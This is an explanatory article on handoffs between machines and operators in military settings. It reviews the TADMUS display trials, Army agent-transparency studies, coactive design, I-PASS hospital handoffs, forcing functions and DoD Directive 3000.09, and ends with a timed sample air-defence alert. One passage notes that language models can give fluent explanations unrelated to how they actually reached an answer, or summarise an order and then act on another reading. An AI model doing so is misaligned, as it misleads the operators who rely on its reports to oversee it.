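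The new display was for the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting for the captain. It used the ship's existing data but showed it as pictures where possible. One panel plotted a contact's altitude against its range and replayed its path whenever an officer selected it, so nobody had to remember its earlier altitude. Another showed the earliest and latest times each planned response would work.

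The "basis for assessment" panel dealt with mistaken beliefs about what a contact was. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that it sorted the data into evidence for an assessment, evidence against it, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. Suppose an aircraft has left a military airfield and isn't answering the radio. Under "threat", the panel might list those two facts as evidence for the assessment and a steady climb as evidence against it. It would also list the assumption that the aircraft is armed, which might prompt the captain to send a friendly aircraft to check.

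Hutchins and her co-authors call most of this a status display, which shows the user what is known. A command display shows the user what to do but not why, so an officer who wants to check its advice has to infer what might have prompted it.

### What the eight teams did

Each team ran two scenarios with the new display and two without it. Independent experts judged which contacts were critical and whether the teams had taken the actions that the rules of engagement required.

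| What the researchers measured | With the new display |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts named early and midway through | More (p < 0.05) |
| Critical contacts named late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More (p < 0.05) |
| Warnings, and fire-control radar pointed at threats | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer (p < 0.05) |
| Questions about ambiguous orders | Slightly more, not significant |

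The last row may be the most interesting for handoffs. Morrison and colleagues noticed that officers with the display tended to refer to tracks more precisely, which encouraged their teams to ask which track an unclear order referred to. If the increase in questions was real, the extra questions were grounding acts, even though they could make the display look like a failure on a measure of communication.

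The tested display didn't help teams find tracks on the map. It wasn't linked to the ship's map display, so an officer who selected a track on one screen still had to find it on the other. Teams asked about track locations as often as before, and two people could still look at different aircraft while discussing the same track number. The researchers added a map to the next version.

The results are encouraging but not strong. According to the paper's abstract, the teams needed significantly fewer exchanges to clarify the situation. But in the detailed results, the significant drop is in exchanges of sensor data, and clarifications as a whole didn't change. The test for that drop seems to have counted two comparisons from each of the eight teams as if they came from 16 separate teams, and even so the drop only just reached significance.

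The display also classified each contact as a threat or non-threat. The published results do not show how officers performed when that classification was wrong, which a test for automation bias would need to measure. The claim that the evidence panel would prevent attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft rests on the officers' ratings of the panel. They liked it and said it helped when the data conflicted and they had time, but during the scenarios they mostly used the quick-look panels.

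### Training teams to volunteer information

The programme also trained teams to share information before anyone asked for it. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analysed an experiment with 12 five-person teams at two Navy schools. Some teams had no special training. Others learned to watch for overloaded colleagues, help them, and pass on information they would need. In a third group, the tactical action officer also periodically gave everyone a short summary of the situation.

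After a summary, the others had to speak up only if they knew something that differed from it. This makes silence more informative. If the officer has just said that a contact is climbing, an operator who can see it descending knows that the officer is mistaken.

Observers scored the teams from 1 to 7 before and after training. The trained teams improved more than the untrained ones in both performance (p = 0.011) and teamwork (p = 0.008). The scenarios' stress level made no significant difference to the scores. The experiment supports the training as a way to improve teams, but offers little evidence that it gives them the protection from stress that the Navy wanted.

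The scores depended on observers' judgement, and each site had different observers. This is a serious weakness because researchers on the same programme later had trouble getting raters to agree when scoring with its performance index. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, call adequate agreement a "major challenge" and describe how they redesigned the index and retrained the raters.

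The full training programme would have taken about 12½ hours. For a combined trial of the display and the training, the researchers cut this to five and a half hours and added a 45-minute tutorial on the display for the two senior officers. They planned to compare eight teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. This design can show whether the combination works, but not how much each part contributes. The trial was still under way in 1999.

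The Army later borrowed the Navy's method for debriefing teams. *A Team Training Field Research Study* (Johnston, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) compared four infantry squads given three and a half days of training in casualty care and teamwork with four given one day of standard training. The squads with the longer course did better on learning, teamwork and performance. But the researchers couldn't assign squads at random, and extra practice alone might explain much of the difference.

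### Showing the machine's plan, reasons and doubts

TADMUS showed officers the evidence about a contact, while later Army experiments showed operators the workings of a software agent that made recommendations. The researchers, led by Jessie Chen of the Army Research Laboratory, divided what an agent can show into three levels: its planned action, its reasons, and the outcome it expects, including how uncertain that outcome is.

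In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Chen and colleagues had people direct several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, an intelligent agent recommended a first plan and a backup. The first plan was wrong in three missions out of eight because the agent hadn't taken into account information such as the commander's intent. An operator who always accepted the first plan would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time.

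Operators made better choices when the display added reasons, and better still when it also added uncertainty. They didn't report a higher workload or take longer to respond. According to the Army laboratory's summary of this research in Military Embedded Systems, people given more information were better at both accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. Both improvements matter because a display that only makes people suspicious will lead them to reject more correct plans as well as more incorrect ones.

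Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, found that operators' trust matched the agent's reliability more closely as transparency increased. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that also showing the agent's uncertainty didn't raise trust further. This isn't necessarily a reason to leave uncertainty out, since disclosing it should sometimes lower trust.

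Adding more explanation can make performance worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people guided a convoy with help from a route-planning agent that was right about two-thirds of the time. Seeing the agent's reasons made operators who knew little about their surroundings less likely to accept bad routes. But when the reasons included still more detail, performance fell and operators went along with the agent more often. The extra detail may have been hard to interpret, and operators who can't evaluate an explanation may be reassured just by having one.

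These results are also difficult to apply to language models. In such experiments, researchers have matched the agents' reasons to their recommendations. A language model can write a fluent reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer, so an operator who checks the reason learns less about the answer. Displaying the data the model used, with dates and sources, would be safer than displaying its explanation.

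### Observable, predictable and directable

Seeing a machine's reasons doesn't let an operator do anything about them. Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out a broader requirement in *Coactive Design* (2014), a method for designing robots that depend on people and people who depend on robots. Lindley and colleagues still treat it as a foundation for work with AI agents. It has three parts:

- Observable: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state, and what the other knows about the task.
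- Predictable: each can rely on what the other will do when planning its own actions.
- Directable: each can change what the other does.

The method turns these into questions for every step of a task. The designers ask who can do the step, who could help, and what each would have to see, expect or control to help. For example, if a person is supposed to stop a launch, they must be able to see that a launch is coming, know how much time remains, and have a control that works within that time.

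A system can meet part of the requirement and still be dangerous. The Patriot officer near Karbala could abort a launch, so the system was directable in principle, but he apparently hadn't predicted that his order would cause a launch. The TADMUS display, by contrast, showed officers a great deal, but the tested version didn't let them override its threat assessments and priorities, which they told the researchers they wanted to do.

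Johnson's team used the method for its entry in the virtual round of a US robotics contest in 2013 and came first. This is encouraging, but the team had other strengths, and nobody tested the same entry without the method. The three words are more useful as a checklist for finding gaps than as a design measure with a known effect on errors.

### The hospital handoff

The best evidence on handoffs comes from medicine, where thousands happen every day and researchers can count the harm afterwards. When doctors change shifts, the departing doctor briefs the arriving one on each patient, and I-PASS is a fixed order for doing this. The letters stand for the five parts listed in the table. The right-hand column shows where the analogy with handoffs involving a machine holds.

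| Part | What happens in the hospital | Between a machine and an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | The speaker says how sick the patient is | Transfers as an urgency label, if both sides use one scale |
| Patient summary | Events so far and the current plan | Transfers, but may take too long |
| Action list | What to do, who does it and by when | Transfers well |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do then | Transfers if someone has written the contingencies in advance |
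| Synthesis by receiver | The listener restates it and asks questions | Transfers poorly when the receiver is a machine |

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector, Srivastava and colleagues, 2014) reports results from 10,740 admissions before and after the I-PASS handoff method was introduced at nine children's hospital programmes in North America. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from care fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The spoken handoff took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after the change.

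The study compared the hospitals with their own earlier records, so some other change over the same months could have contributed to the reduction in errors. This is less likely because the rate of unpreventable injuries stayed about the same (3.0 per 100 before, 2.8 after), and a general change in the patients or in how researchers counted would probably have affected that rate too. The reduction in errors was significant at six of the nine sites.

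Besides changing the order of the conversation, the hospitals trained the doctors, watched them do handoffs and gave them feedback, and ran a campaign to keep the practice going. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the five letters, so a navy that adopted only the letters shouldn't expect a 23% reduction.

Read-back has had a smaller but more direct test. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) had hospital laboratory staff ask the person receiving each result by phone to repeat it. They found 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%) and could correct them immediately. These were mistakes that repeating the words can catch, such as a wrong name or value.

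The synthesis step in I-PASS goes further than read-back because the listener has to restate the message in their own words. A doctor who has misunderstood will usually give a summary that sounds wrong to the speaker. This check depends on the summary and the later action coming from the same understanding. A language model can summarise an order correctly and then act on a different reading of it, and rule-based software can only return what somebody typed. It would be more useful for a machine to state its next action and the condition that will trigger it, such as "I will fire at this track as soon as a launcher is ready". The operator can check that statement against what happens next.

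Military crews can also have less time than hospital staff. A conversation of two and a half minutes is short on a ward, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute in total. Doctors can prepare for a handoff because hospital shifts change at known hours, while a military handoff often starts when an alarm sounds.

### Making people think before they accept

A different approach is to slow people down on purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this, called "cognitive forcing functions", in an experiment with 199 people who had to choose lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in pictures of meals. A simulated AI system made suggestions, some of them wrong. One version made people choose for themselves before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

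People who used these versions followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so those most likely to accept a machine's answer without checking may gain the least.

Dislike of forced checks matters in practice, because crews tend to find ways around equipment that annoys them. The captain of the McCain had put his ship in a mode that removed a confirmation step. A forced check on every contact will also soon become a reflex that takes up time without making anyone think.

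A 30-second wait is too long for a one-minute decision. Asking the operator to classify the contact before the machine's label appears might take five seconds, and she could then compare the label with her own judgment. A
staff with an hour to plan would benefit even more from drafting its own plan first, since the team at the Army War College had trouble setting aside a machine's plan once it had seen it. Nobody seems to have tested either use with a military crew and a real deadline.

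### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent trials have mostly tested ways to build shared understanding before or after the action. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people supervised uncrewed ground vehicles in a simulation that was paused five times to test what they knew about each vehicle. They then reviewed the mission with an experimenter, either with a new visual replay tool, with a screen recording, or by talking it through. The replay tool improved their awareness of the situation more than the other two methods, but it didn't significantly improve team performance. A better understanding of the vehicles may take longer to improve performance, or the task may not have required it.

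Lindley and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 with differing results. In one, ten design teams used a system that drew each person's understanding of a project as a diagram and merged the diagrams. The teams reported a stronger shared understanding afterwards, but people can feel they agree while meaning different things. The other study gave AI agents files describing the context of their work. The files raised the cost of running the agents and generally didn't improve their success.

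The second result is a warning against relying on writing everything down for the machine to prevent misunderstandings. The agents were doing ordinary computer work with no deadline, so the result is weak evidence about weapons. But the same problem could easily occur with a long file of orders, where the one line that has changed since yesterday is hard to tell from the rest.

In the puzzle experiments, immediate feedback combined with a small reward helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers. Immediate feedback would be easy to add to a simulator, and a crew could then learn within minutes which of the machine's labels were false.

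### What the rules require

The main US rule on the subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give them feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements correspond fairly well to being observable and directable. The directive also requires that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, if it loses communications, not select and attack targets that an operator hadn't already chosen.

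The current text dates from January 2023, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revision in 2026. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, April 2026) still quotes the 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon as the most commonly cited one: a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

The directive's interface requirements are sensible but set no measurable standard. They don't specify how quickly a trained operator must be able to identify the mode, or what percentage of operators must get it right. The Patriot's makers could have argued in 2003 that its mode was visible to a trained operator. The directive also applies only to weapon systems, but several of the handoffs in the 2026 cases took place in software that only advised people. An intelligence report drafted with a chatbot, or a target list in Maven,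 can lead to an attack without being part of a weapon system.

The National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming made broader recommendations, though most were for research. The committee found that showing people in real time what a system is doing makes up for much of what they lose when automation takes them out of the loop. It distinguished this from explanations, which take longer to absorb and are more useful in training or planning. It recommended that developers involve human-performance specialists from the beginning and test the person and the system together. The Navy had to put physical throttles back on its destroyers because it had left this work until later.

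Hepworth and his co-authors think detailed human control is the wrong goal. They argue that it turns into micromanagement as machines become more capable, and that commanders should instead give a machine their intent, its limits and an acceptable level of risk, as they would a trusted subordinate. This would reduce the number of handoffs, but each would have to convey more. Armies can command people this way because years of common training fill in what an order leaves out. Hepworth and his co-authors judge that machines meet several of the principles involved only in some contexts, and they support their proposal with an imagined operation, not a trial.

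### A sample message, and what one minute leaves of it

The message below is an invented, untested example that combines the measures in this section. An air-defence computer is handing a track to an operator, who has one minute to decide. The times assume speech at 150 words a minute, with each digit of the track number counted as a word.

| Field | Message | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "Track three-one-five-two, unidentified, descending from the north-west, twelve miles out." | 13 | 5.2 |
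| Source | "One radar. No other sensor has it." | 7 | 2.8 |
| Age of data | "Position two seconds old. IFF query forty seconds old." | 9 | 3.6 |
| Confidence | "Certain something is there. Six in ten it is a missile." | 11 | 4.4 |
| Current mode | "Automatic mode, launchers on standby: ready means fire." | 8 | 3.2 |
| What changed | "In the last minute it turned towards us and began descending." | 11 | 4.4 |
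| If nobody answers | "If nobody answers, launchers stay on standby and nothing fires." | 10 | 4.0 |
| Total | | 69 | 27.6 |

The object field has both a number and a description, so that two people looking at different aircraft have a chance to notice the mismatch. The confidence field separates whether something is there from what it is, a distinction missing from NORAD's "high confidence" in 1979. The field should include a figure such as "six in ten" only if tests have confirmed it, and should otherwise read "identity unknown". The mode field states what the next order will do, because the mode's name alone wouldn't have helped an officer who had forgotten what the mode did.

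Suppose the operator needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 6 to restate the message, 20 to check one other source, and 15 to decide and act. Adding the time for the full message brings the total to 73.6 seconds, which is 13.6 seconds too long.

Source, age of data, confidence and what changed have to go. Together they take 15.2 seconds, and without them the sequence lasts 58.4. Dropping only three of the four isn't enough, since even the three longest save just 12.4 seconds. The operator is left with the object, the mode and the result of not answering:

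"Track three-one-five-two is unidentified and descending from the north-west, twelve miles out. The system is in automatic mode with launchers on standby, and it will fire if they are set to ready. If nobody answers, they stay on standby and nothing fires."

These three fields stay because an operator who gets one of them wrong may act on the wrong aircraft or fire without meaning to, and she has no time to recover. The dropped fields concern whether the contact is hostile, which she can partly find out in the 20 seconds she has to check another source. Cutting that check to save time instead would be a mistake, because comparing warnings with independent sensors exposed the false nuclear alarms. The word "unidentified" also preserves the most important part of the confidence field, since "missile" would present a guess as a fact.

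Putting the message on a screen would save some time. At 240 words a minute, she could read all seven fields in about 17 seconds, and the sequence would overrun by only about 3 seconds. Dropping the source and the age of the data would make it fit. But she would be reading when she needed to look at the radar picture, and the people around her wouldn't hear the message, so they couldn't notice if it was wrong.

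The crew could also agree in advance that the computer will mention the age of the data only when it is older than, say, ten seconds. In this example, it would then report only the old IFF query. The Navy's teams learned to speak up only about differences, and this rule saves time for the same reason. It is safe only if the software checks the age every time and the screen shows that it has done so. In 2026, some of Centcom's staff relied on a similar rule that the software had never been given.
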